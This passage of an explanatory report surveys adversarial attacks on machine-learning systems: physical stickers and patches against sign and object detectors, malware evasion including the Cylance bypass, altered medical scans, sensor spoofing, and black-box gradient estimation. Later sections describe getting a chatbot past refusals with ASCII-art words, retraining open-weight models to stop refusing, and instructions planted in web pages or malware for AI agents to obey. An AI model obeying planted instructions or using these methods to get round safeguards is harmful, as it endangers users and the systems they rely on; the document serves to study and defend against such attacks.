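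BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts. If DARPA counts its 24-month schedule from that February, the vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. As of early December 2026, no results from either exercise appear to be public. Kitware, a contractor, expects its approach to uncover weaknesses that might otherwise stay hidden until deployment.

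The case for SABER still rests on argument. DARPA has good reasons to doubt that defences tested in the laboratory will perform the same way in the field, but it has not yet published a comparison of laboratory and field results.

### The price of realism

Field tests are hard to repeat and produce little data. Armory's overhead-photograph scenario has 4,500 test pictures, and anyone can run a defence on the same ones again. A drone can fly only so many missions in a week, and the weather varies. If it completed 16 of 20 missions when left alone and 12 of 20 under attack, P would be 0.75. But a gap at least this wide would appear in more than a fifth of such comparisons even if the attack did nothing and the drone always had a 70% chance of success. A small improvement in a defence would be even harder to detect. The vehicle's average speed should be easier to measure than the drone's success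 rate, because each run gives a number instead of a yes or no.

Much of the work is also secret, because SABER targets systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, and a published attack would help an enemy. DARPA has to approve any publication, and only people with a SECRET clearance or higher can take part in the exercises. But this secrecy removes the outside scrutiny that Draper wanted for GARD. If DARPA reports that an attack from the literature failed in the field, other researchers may not be able to check whether the attack could never have worked or the team carried it out badly.

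Finally, each result describes a particular system at a particular time. Bastian chose a vehicle and a drone that differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement, and argues that attack methods developed on both should also apply to new systems. The methods may carry over, but the measured damage could change with a new camera, a retrained model or a different season. It could also change with what the enemy knows. For example, a drone might withstand SABER's attackers for a week because they never obtained its weights, then fail once an enemy shoots one down and extracts the weights from the wreckage.

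## Whether attacks computed on exact inputs work through a camera or microphone

SABER's field results are not public, but researchers have been printing adversarial examples and photographing them since 2016. An attack computed for exact pixel values is usually much weaker when seen through a camera. An attacker who plans for the camera can recover much of the lost strength, generally by making a larger and more visible change. Attacks did poorly in the largest test on commercial cars, though the camera was probably not the main reason.

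### What a camera does to a computed change

The first obstacle is the printer, which cannot reproduce every colour exactly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe several more in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. An attacker can put stickers on a road sign but cannot control the background, which changes as a car approaches. The distance, angle and light change too. A camera may also fail to register a very faint change, which limits how subtle an attack can be.

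Distance weakens an attack by merging neighbouring pixels. In the linear model from earlier, an attacker with exact control and a budget of 8 brightness levels could move the score by 0.96. Suppose that a more distant camera records only the average of each two-by-two block in each colour, and software then enlarges the picture to its original size. The attacker's changes cancel out in any block where two of the four values were raised and the other two lowered. If the signs of the weights are scattered at random, the attack moves the score by only about 0.24.

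An attacker who expected the averaging would have shifted each block as a whole, moving the score by the 0.36 worked out earlier. Hiding the stop sign requires moving the score by 0.5. An attacker with exact control needs a budget of about 4 brightness levels to do this. An attacker working through the distant camera needs about 11 if they planned for the averaging and about 17 if they didn't.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* measured some of these effects separately on 1,000 stored images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with two methods and fewer than 20% of those made with a third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the attacks computed in many small steps.

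### The exchange of 2016 to 2018

In that paper, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio also tested altered pictures that they had printed on an office printer, photographed with a phone held roughly straight in ordinary indoor light, and cropped automatically. They had the weights of the classifier, Inception v3, and did not account for the camera when computing the attacks. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen pictures.

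| Attack, with a budget of 16 brightness levels | Accuracy on stored files | Accuracy on photographs | Attacks undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method (many steps) | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class (many steps towards the label the model finds least plausible) | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

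The attack that caused the most errors on stored files caused the fewest on photographs, so ranking the attacks by their results on exact inputs would have picked the least effective one for a camera. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. When the test used only pictures on which the attack had worked with high confidence, the share of basic iterative attacks undone by printing and photographing rose from 40% to 60%.

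Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a camera on a car does not stay at one distance. They attacked YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. They altered 100 cropped pictures of stop signs by up to 51 brightness levels, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. Printing and photographing undid 32% of the iterative attacks at half a metre and 86% at one and a half metres. The second figure is less reliable because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance.

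Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake, though it misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

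In one of their own experiments, however, moving further away helped the attacker. When they used the fast gradient sign method against a separate sign classifier, the share of attacks undone fell from 70% to 22% as distance increased. They attributed this to the coarser patterns that the attack on the classifier produced. They also conceded that their method for attacking YOLO wasted effort on irrelevant parts of the model's output.

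The reply came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the changing viewpoint part of the optimisation, a method they called Expectation Over Transformation. Let t be a transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and let T be the range of transformations the attacker expects. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

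average over t in T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen label, d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the transformation, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about that difference. The average covers too many transformations to compute exactly, so the attacker samples it:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations from T.
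2. Apply each one to the current x′ and run the results through the model.
3. Work backwards through the model and the transformation to get the gradient for x′, and average it over the batch.
4. Adjust x′ and start again with new transformations.

For solid objects, the transformation includes rendering the object from a random angle, and x′ is the colouring of its surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. Their range T covered any rotation, lighting from half to double strength, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. They took 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%.

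This disproved the idea that no pattern could work from most angles, at least for a classifier whose weights the attacker knows. It was weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera moved only between 2.5 and 3 units from the object, while Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance.

Eykholt and colleagues designed an attack to work across a wider range of distances. They optimised the pattern over photographs of real stop signs taken from different positions and over artificial changes to the images, and confined it to a few black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti. Their classifier, which knew 17 types of American road sign, classified the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit at all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, from 5 to 40 feet. In video from a car approaching the sign at no more than 20 mph, it made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled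 frames. A second classifier made the intended mistake at 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

The researchers had the weights of both classifiers and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With rougher, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the intended mistake about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other.

Lu's group criticised the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they reported that the signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, two standard detectors that must find the sign for themselves. They doubted that any pattern could keep working through so many changes of view, and wrote that "there is currently no evidence that such patterns exist." Two months later, three members of the group described an attack that fooled both detectors, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*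 (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They also used it to make physical objects that worked, although the changes had to be large.

Eykholt's team also found that its original stickers were not enough to fool object detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, the team extended the method so that a poster or stickers could hide a stop sign from a detector, and inconspicuous stickers could make it detect one that wasn't there. By mid-2018 both sides had shown that physical attacks on detectors were possible, but no one knew how often they would work outside a planned demonstration.

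### The price of tolerance

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally requires a larger change to the object if it has to work across a wider range of transformations. A pattern that has to work at many angles may also be weaker at each of them. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, found this for patches (small printed patterns that an attacker can place in a scene) optimised over many rotations. The size of the patch in the picture mattered more than any other factor they studied.

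*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) found that placing patches at vulnerable points in stored images raised their success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions. An attacker with a sticker can choose where to put it on an object, but usually can't control where the object appears in the frame. The attack in *Adversarial camera stickers* avoids this problem by putting a translucent sticker on the lens, where it moves with the camera, but the attacker needs physical access to the camera.

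Many successful physical attacks are easy to see, though this matters less when nobody is watching the machine. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on Faster R-CNN, calls its altered stop signs "overt" and says people would probably notice them but not be fooled about what the sign was.

Attacks can sometimes work through a camera without visible changes to the image. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the set-up of Kurakin and colleagues with six pictures and changes limited to between 2 and 16 brightness levels. This time the researchers computed the loss from the model's predictions on physical images, so the attack took account of the printer and camera. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The same patterns worked poorly when given to the model as stored files, which is an exception to DARPA's view that tests with exact inputs give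 an upper bound on how well attacks work. However, the photographs were close-ups of flat prints, which are much easier to attack than a road sign seen from an approaching car.

### The same patches in files and in photographs

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), the set of photographed patches that Armory uses, allows a more direct comparison. The researchers used averaging over transformations to make 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple or a suitcase. They inserted the patches into stored images and also printed them. Using their phones, 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches in public places. The table gives the share of patches that the detector mistook for the intended object when the attacker had that detector's weights.

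| Detector | All sizes, inserted | All sizes, photographed | Small patches, inserted | Small patches, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Much of the attack's apparent loss of strength in the physical world, which is at least two-thirds in the first two columns, came from the photographed patches being smaller. They typically covered about 2% of the picture, while the inserted patches covered 5% to 25%. Among patches that covered less than 10%, success was low in both settings, and on Faster R-CNN it was higher in the photographs.

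Even when any false detection counts as a success, the patches succeed less often in photographs than in stored images. For small patches, the success rate fell from 80% to 41% on Faster R-CNN and by more than half on the other two detectors. This comparison is still not quite fair, because the small photographed patches were smaller on average than the small inserted ones.

Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports results for two attacks on DAPRICOT, the version with green screens. Masked PGD made the detector report the intended object in 99% of cases, and Robust DPatch did so in 56%. Neither attack was printed, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much exact control of the input helps an attacker.

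Masked PGD is projected gradient descent confined to one block of pixels. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a guide to the SecML-Torch software library, defines the block with a mask that holds a one for every pixel the attacker may change and a zero everywhere else. In the guide's example, altering a block of 20 by 120 pixels cuts a classifier's accuracy on a batch of pictures from 100% to 0%. The attack computes a separate pattern for each picture, and each pattern only has to work on that picture. Robust DPatch instead crops, rotates and brightens or darkens the picture at random while it optimises the patch, so that the patch will tolerate such changes.

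Tolerance may explain some of the 43-point gap, but Robust DPatch also seems to be a weak attack. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* compares it with another attack, Adversarial Patch, on simulated street scenes. Robust DPatch lowered the detector's score there from 0.79 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Adversarial Patch lowered it to 0.38 with half as many steps. Drenkow and colleagues say the original version of Adversarial Patch also averages over rotation, position and size. The gap between 99% and 56% therefore doesn't measure how much exact control helps an attacker. A fair test would run the same attack with and without the random transformations and change nothing else.

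### Sound

For speech, Armory compared an attack computed for a single perfect path from the sound to the model with one computed to work over several paths, which imitate echoes. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number spoken. When the added sound had a hundredth of the power of the speech, the error rate was 46% for the single-path attack and 96% for the multi-path attack. With much quieter added sound, the rates were 33% and 38%.

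Tolerance did not weaken the attack here. The echoes may have helped, since they alone raised the error rate from 10% to 13%. But all of this was simulated, without a loudspeaker or a microphone. Kurakin and colleagues describe work from 2016 in which real phones recognised voice commands in sounds that people heard as unintelligible speech. That attacker did not have to hide a small change in an ordinary recording, so the result is little evidence of how well such a change would work when played aloud in a room.

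### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its model. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which road markings led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. Successes like these prove that an attack is possible, but not that it would work on other cars.

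Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from leading brands. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two substitute detectors because they did not have the cars' own detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park.

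Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both hiding a stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for models their attackers had not seen.

Wang and colleagues think a major reason is that many cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every stretch of the approach in which the car could recognise it. To make the car see a false sign, it has to work only once. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates in m such stretches, then

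chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of creating one = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign, which requires success in all five, and about a 97% chance of creating one, which requires success in at least one. An average over video frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to printed attacks on detectors whose weights they had. The Eykholt attack hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Its calculated success rate against a car with a memory was 6.6%. The true rate may be higher, because the formula treats the stretches as independent, and a pattern that works at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of working at 15.

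But memory can't explain all the failures. One of the four cars showed no evidence of memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car that the attacks fooled did have a memory. Differences between the substitute detectors and the cars' own models probably matter a good deal. The slow driving may also have made the attacks less likely to work. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the test cars had far more time to recognise each sign.

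The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% is therefore a poor measure of how a camera affects an attack, because the original papers had also tested printed patterns in front of cameras. The model, the software around it and the driving conditions changed between the tests.

### How to separate the causes

A clearer test would use one deployed car and change one thing at a time. The testers would compute a pattern using the weights of the car's own model, insert it into frames recorded by the car's camera, and count the errors. They would then print the pattern and film it with the same camera, from the same positions and at the same size. The difference in errors would show how much of the attack's effect is lost to printing, light and the sensor. Repeating the test with the whole car running would show how much more of the effect its memory and other software remove.

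Repeating these tests with a pattern computed on a substitute model would measure what the attacker loses by not having the weights. SABER plans to attack a vehicle at several levels of access, which could provide that measurement. The testers would also need an unaltered sign and one with a random pattern of the same size, because detectors miss some signs anyway and any large sticker may hide part of the lettering. Outside researchers can rarely run the full comparison because, unlike a manufacturer, they have neither the weights nor a way to feed stored frames into the car.

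## Who has exact control of inputs in practice

A carmaker can feed stored frames into its own car, but an outsider with a sticker can only change what is in front of the camera. Many other systems have no camera between the attacker and the model. Malware authors, people who upload pictures and chatbot users all supply part of the model's input directly. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) points out that attackers can exploit a deployed model's errors without breaking into it, though some attacks are harder to deliver than others. Hospital staff, plant operators and intruders may be able to overwrite more of the input, but they often have easier ways to get what they want.

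### Malware authors choose the bytes

The author of a malicious program decides every byte of the file that a detector reads, but the program must still run. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe what this does to an attack. A detector uses a function φ to turn a program z into a list of features, x = φ(z). An attacker who knows the model can compute the change δ to those features that would best fool it. But φ usually can't be run backwards, so the attacker has to edit the program and see which features come out. If T is the series of edits, the result is

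φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects, the features that changed only because the edits required it. If the attacker copies in a piece of harmless code to add one feature, for example, the other functions which that code calls come along too.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four limits on such an attacker. The attacker can make only certain edits, must keep the program working, must make the result look plausible to an analyst, and must choose edits that survive processing such as the removal of unused code. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that there is no strict limit on the amount of change, because nobody requires the new file to resemble the old one, so a perturbation budget ε describes this attacker badly. Within their four limits, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered Android apps that evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version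 of it. Each app took a few minutes.

Recent attacks need less knowledge. In *PhantomCall* (2026), the attacker sees only a detector's label and score. The attack inserts working but useless functions at random points in Windows malware, and uses the score to search for filler code that makes the file look less suspicious. The best version evaded three research detectors 85–100% of the time. In tests, 86–97% of the altered programs still behaved as before. Many of the rest seem to have failed because they read extra data from a fixed position at the end of their own file, and the inserted code had moved that data. The attacker could set any byte in these files but could not freely move the existing ones.

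Three commercial antivirus engines did better, missing 14–18% of the altered files, while ClamAV, which relies on known byte patterns, missed 74%. The attack tuned these files to two of the research detectors, so an attacker who could tune them to a commercial engine might evade it more often. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) similarly found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted altered malware, while some of the other engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 engines, were highly vulnerable.

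*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) seems less reassuring. Its attacker could add references to Windows functions but not remove them, and this cut the number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file by 54.5% on average. The results are compatible, because the count can halve while the strongest engines still detect the file. The count is also a poor guide to whether the file would evade a victim's defences, since a victim usually runs only one product.

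### The bypass of Cylance's detector

In the best-documented bypass of a commercial detector, the attackers controlled the file's bytes and had full access to the model. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber, who wrote that they were "not AI experts", studied Cylance's antivirus product. The product stored an encrypted copy of its model on each customer's machine. The researchers wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function, which rated files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

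The model used about 7,000 features. Some were hard to change without damaging a program, but many depended on the text strings in the file, and anyone can add text to the end of a file. The researchers also found a list of exceptions for particular families of legitimate software, including an online game. They guessed that the model had learned to associate text from that game with legitimate software. When they added the game's strings to a modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

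CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security notice, gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. Cylance issued a patch three days after learning of the problem. The patch removed the features easiest to tamper with, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still bypass the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers not to rely on a single layer of detection. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

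The researchers had white-box access but didn't need gradients, because they found one large bias and exploited it by hand. It is less clear whether criminals did the same. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode, Bruce Draper of DARPA said that malware makers had fooled the detector of a company called "Syvance" in the transcript, probably Cylance, as early as 2017 and then attacked its customers. The CERT Coordination Center's notice records only the researchers' 2019 bypass.

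### People who upload pictures and video

Someone who uploads a photograph sets every pixel of the file, but the website may shrink, crop or compress it before the model receives it. Such changes weaken attacks that depend on exact pixel values. But the software usually processes the same file the same way every time, so an uploader who works out the steps can plan for them.

Uploaders rarely have the model's weights, but Lohn's demonstration indicates that an attack would take little further work if they did. Using an exact copy of a common image classifier, Lohn changed a photograph of a university building so slightly that people would struggle to notice. The classifier's answer went from "castle" with 85.8% confidence to "triceratops" with 99.9%. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

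Some services try to take away users' exact control of the input by asking them to photograph themselves live. NIST's taxonomy reports that ID.me, an identity-checking service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of someone else. A mask only works through the camera. A deepfake can also be shown to the camera on a screen, but the attacker may be able to replace the camera's feed with a file instead and so regain exact control. The same service can therefore face attackers who have exact control and attackers who don't.

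### Medical images and billing

Doctors have legitimate access to the data stream and sometimes a financial reason to misuse it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cites the size of the US health economy, about $3.3 trillion in 2016, and an estimate that fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to codes for diagnoses and treatments. Some providers "upcode", choosing codes that bring higher payments than the patient's condition justifies, and insurers respond by demanding test results as proof.

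Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would eventually require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses from an image. The doctor who takes the picture and submits the file would then control every pixel in it. To test whether an attack would work, they trained three classifiers and used projected gradient descent to alter images in ways people could not see.

| Accuracy | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung on X-ray | Melanoma |
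|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Attacker has the weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker uses a substitute model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

The substitute had the same architecture as the target, which probably helped. Finlayson and colleagues think a real attacker could often guess the architecture, because published medical systems tend to adapt one of a few standard models. Medical images also suit this attacker because clinics take them from fixed positions under controlled conditions, so a change needn't work at new angles or in new lighting. Specialists also often disagree about borderline cases, so a reviewer would struggle to prove that anyone had tampered with an image.

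One hypothetical case is based on a real fraud by a Florida dermatologist, who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and was sentenced to 22 years in prison. If an insurer required a model's approval for each operation, such a doctor could alter the images until the model gave it. An insurer could also alter images so that a model found fewer patients eligible for an expensive operation. Finlayson and colleagues showed that altered images would make the classifiers fail, but the scenario also depended on insurers using algorithms to make these decisions.

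Without such a check, it is much simpler for the doctor to report a false diagnosis, which requires no image and no knowledge of machine learning. For example, Medicare pays more for a diabetic patient who also has congestive heart failure (Dowd, 2025, *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*), so a dishonest provider can commit fraud by entering the second diagnosis for a patient who doesn't have it.

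### Altered scans in a hospital network

An intruder can get the same control over inputs as the doctor. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested this in a working hospital, with its permission. They hid a small computer on the connection between a CT scanner and the hospital's image network. Installing it took 30 seconds once they were in the room, and they controlled it by radio from a waiting area about 20 metres away. They then scanned a medical dummy and confirmed that they could intercept and alter the scan. The hospital did not effectively encrypt its scans, and its software supplier told the researchers that encrypting them was not common practice.

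To alter scans convincingly, Mirsky and colleagues trained two image-generating networks, one on large lung nodules and the other on tiny harmless ones. The software cuts a small cube out of a scan, erases the middle and has one of the networks fill it in to match the surrounding tissue. The first network adds a tumour and the second removes one. The process is automatic, so malware could run it before a radiologist opens the scan.

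Three radiologists examined 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and found none in 94% of those whose tumours the software had removed. After learning about the attack, they examined another 20 scans and were still wrong about 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals, though this second experiment had only five scans of each kind. Mirsky and colleagues report that the attack also fooled a prize-winning cancer-detection model every time, although their detailed results show that it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients in the first experiment whose tumours had been removed.

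They also tried the cruder method of pasting a saved tumour into a healthy scan. One radiologist who was looking for fakes identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. To deceive a specialist, the attacker therefore needed a good way to choose the pixel values as well as exact control over them.

Unlike a typical adversarial example, the altered scan looks like cancer to a person as well, so the model gives a reasonable answer to false evidence. The attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't have to know that the hospital uses one. Training a model to withstand small changes would not help much, since the tumour is a large change to part of the scan and should change the answer. Mirsky and colleagues recommend encrypting the network and having the scanner attach a digital signature to each scan, which would no longer match if anyone changed the scan afterwards.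 The standard file format already supported signatures, but they had never seen a hospital network use them.

### Sensor readings in industrial plants

A false reading in a power station could do physical damage. In *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) studied this risk for a new generation of small nuclear reactors, whose designers want them to run remotely or autonomously. Models in such a plant would read its sensors and recognise events such as a coolant pump failing. The researchers, from Idaho National Laboratory and two universities, drew up six attack scenarios. In one, an insider with access to the operating environment extracts information about a model. Teams at both universities subverted a model, but they worked with simulators and test equipment, so they began with access that an attacker on a real plant would first have to gain.

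An intruder on a sensor network can set exact readings, but the readings have to be consistent with one another. If the reported temperature of a sealed vessel rises sharply while its pressure stays the same, a simple rule may raise an alarm without machine learning. NIST's taxonomy describes a similar problem in network security, where attack methods borrowed from image research tend to produce inputs that could not occur.

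A plant model may also have far fewer inputs than an image classifier, and Lohn notes that models with few inputs are often harder to fool. In the linear model from earlier, small changes to 3,072 inputs moved the score by 0.96. With only 50 inputs and the same weights, they would move it by

50 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.016

The real difference would probably be smaller, because a model with few inputs is likely to give each one more weight.

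But this intruder has little reason to keep the changes small. No one sees the true reading next to the false one, so any plausible value will do. An intruder who wants to hide a fault could record the readings from a normal day and play them back. This would hide the fault from the model, the operators and the ordinary alarms, and would work just as well in a plant with no model.

### Chatbot users and people who hold the weights

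A chatbot user chooses every character of a message, but the model receives the message as part of a longer text:

developer's instructions + earlier conversation + retrieved documents + user's message

The user is like the attacker in the masked attack on images, who can set any pixel inside one block and none outside it. There is no budget ε, because the user need not start from any particular message. NIST's taxonomy describes an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the word may answer one containing the picture.

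These users often try to get output that the developer has restricted. They usually don't know the weights or the developer's instructions, though some try to make the chatbot reveal the instructions. Services differ in how much they let a user observe and adjust. Some return the probabilities of possible words, which give an attacker more information than the finished answer does.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has white-box access. On their own computer they also control the entire input, including the part that a chatbot's developer would normally write. If they only want forbidden output, they can retrain the model to stop refusing, which may be simpler than searching for a prompt that gets around each refusal. If they want to attack a company that runs the same model as a service, they can prepare attacks with full knowledge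 of the model, but they control only the user's message when using the service.

### Text planted for an agent to read

Outsiders can also reach a model without interacting with it directly. An AI agent that browses the web or reads email takes in text from strangers, and NIST's taxonomy attributes many security problems to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can put an instruction on a web page and hope the agent follows it.

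An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page controls the page but not the text around it in the model's input, and doesn't know what the user asked. The instruction therefore has to work in many possible contexts, just as a sticker on a road sign has to work from many angles. The attacker also usually gets less feedback than a chatbot user, who sees the answer at once and can try again.

In 2025, Check Point Research reported on malware that contained a message to any language model that might analyse it. The attacker controlled the whole file, but not the instructions an analyst would give the model. The message had no effect on the two OpenAI models the company tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. The attempt was crude and both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about planted text in general.

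### When an insider would still attack the model

People who can change a model's input can often change the outcome directly, which is more useful to them. A clerk who can edit the financial records that a model analyses may also be able to edit the resulting decision. In the hospital network that Mirsky and colleagues describe, an intruder who took control of the server that handles radiologists' reports might change a report instead of the scan. An intruder in a power station may be able to send a command to a valve as easily as they can send a false reading to a model.

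Attacking the model makes more sense when the attacker supplies the input and someone else controls everything after it. The doctor in the billing example and a malware author both have exact control of what they submit, but the doctor can't edit the insurer's decision and the malware author can't edit the output of a detector on a victim's computer.

Altering the input can also work better than altering the output when someone checks results afterwards. Suppose an insurer reruns its model on a random 5% of past claims. An employee who changed the model's recorded answer on 100 claims would have only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping every check. If the employee had altered the stored images instead, the model would produce the same wrong answers again and the claims would pass.

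That advantage disappears if the camera records a fingerprint of each image when it takes the picture, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, because an image altered later no longer matches. They also point out that a doctor could get past this check by putting a printed pattern on the lens, so that the camera fingerprints an image that already contains the attack. The doctor would then no longer have exact control of the pixels.

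Finally, small changes can preserve something the attacker needs to keep, such as the patient's identity in a medical image. The simplest way to fool a cancer detector is to submit a picture of another patient's tumour, but an insurer could notice that the picture belongs to someone else or has appeared in an earlier claim, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial example made from the patient's own image would pass both checks.

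The table lists these attackers roughly from the most control over the model's input to the least, with the street sticker added for comparison.

| Attacker | Sets exactly | Main limits | Usual knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person running an open-weight model | The entire input | Affects only their own copy | White-box |
| Intruder on a hospital's image network | Every value in a scan | The scan must convince a radiologist | Often none, and needs none |
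| Intruder on a plant's sensor network | Readings on the channels they reach | Readings must agree with one another | Varies; replaying old readings needs none |
| Doctor submitting images to an insurer | Every pixel of the file | Checks on identity and tampering | Perhaps the architecture |
| Person uploading a picture or video | Every pixel of the file | Resizing and compression by the website | Little beyond the response |
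| Malware author | Every byte of the file | The program must run; features change indirectly | From a verdict to white-box, if the product contains the model |
| Chatbot user | Their own messages | Instructions and documents they don't write | Outputs, sometimes with probabilities |
| Person planting text for an agent | The text of a page or file | Unknown request, retrieval and surrounding text | Usually none |
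| Person with a sticker in the street | No input values | Printing, light, distance and the camera | Usually none |

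## Whether keeping the model secret stops an attacker who can send exact inputs

An upload filter or an insurer's image model usually runs on the company's own servers, so an attacker who controls every pixel of a submitted picture can't see the weights. If the model has no defence, this secrecy makes it harder, but not impossible, to find an input that fools it, and researchers have made the search much easier since 2017. Secrecy seems to protect a model more when it is already robust.

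### Measuring the gradient by trial

An attacker who can see the model's scores can measure the gradient instead of computing it. The crudest method raises one input value slightly, sends the picture, lowers the same value, sends the picture again, and compares the two scores:

gᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] ÷ 2h

Here f is the score for one class, h is a small step, and eᵢ has a one in position i and zeros everywhere else. The attacker needs two queries for every input value. A colour picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. For Inception v3, whose input pictures are 299 pixels square, it takes 536,406, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *ZOO* (2017). A ten-step attack on that model needs ten gradients, or more than five million queries. The attack in *ZOO* uses fewer queries by estimating the slope for a small batch of values and changing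 those before it moves on to the next batch.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that needs fewer queries. The attacker adds a pattern of random noise to the whole picture and sends the result to the model, then subtracts the same pattern from the original picture and sends that. The difference between the two scores measures how much the pattern helps the attack. The attacker averages many patterns, weighting each by its effect on the score, to get a rough gradient for projected gradient descent.

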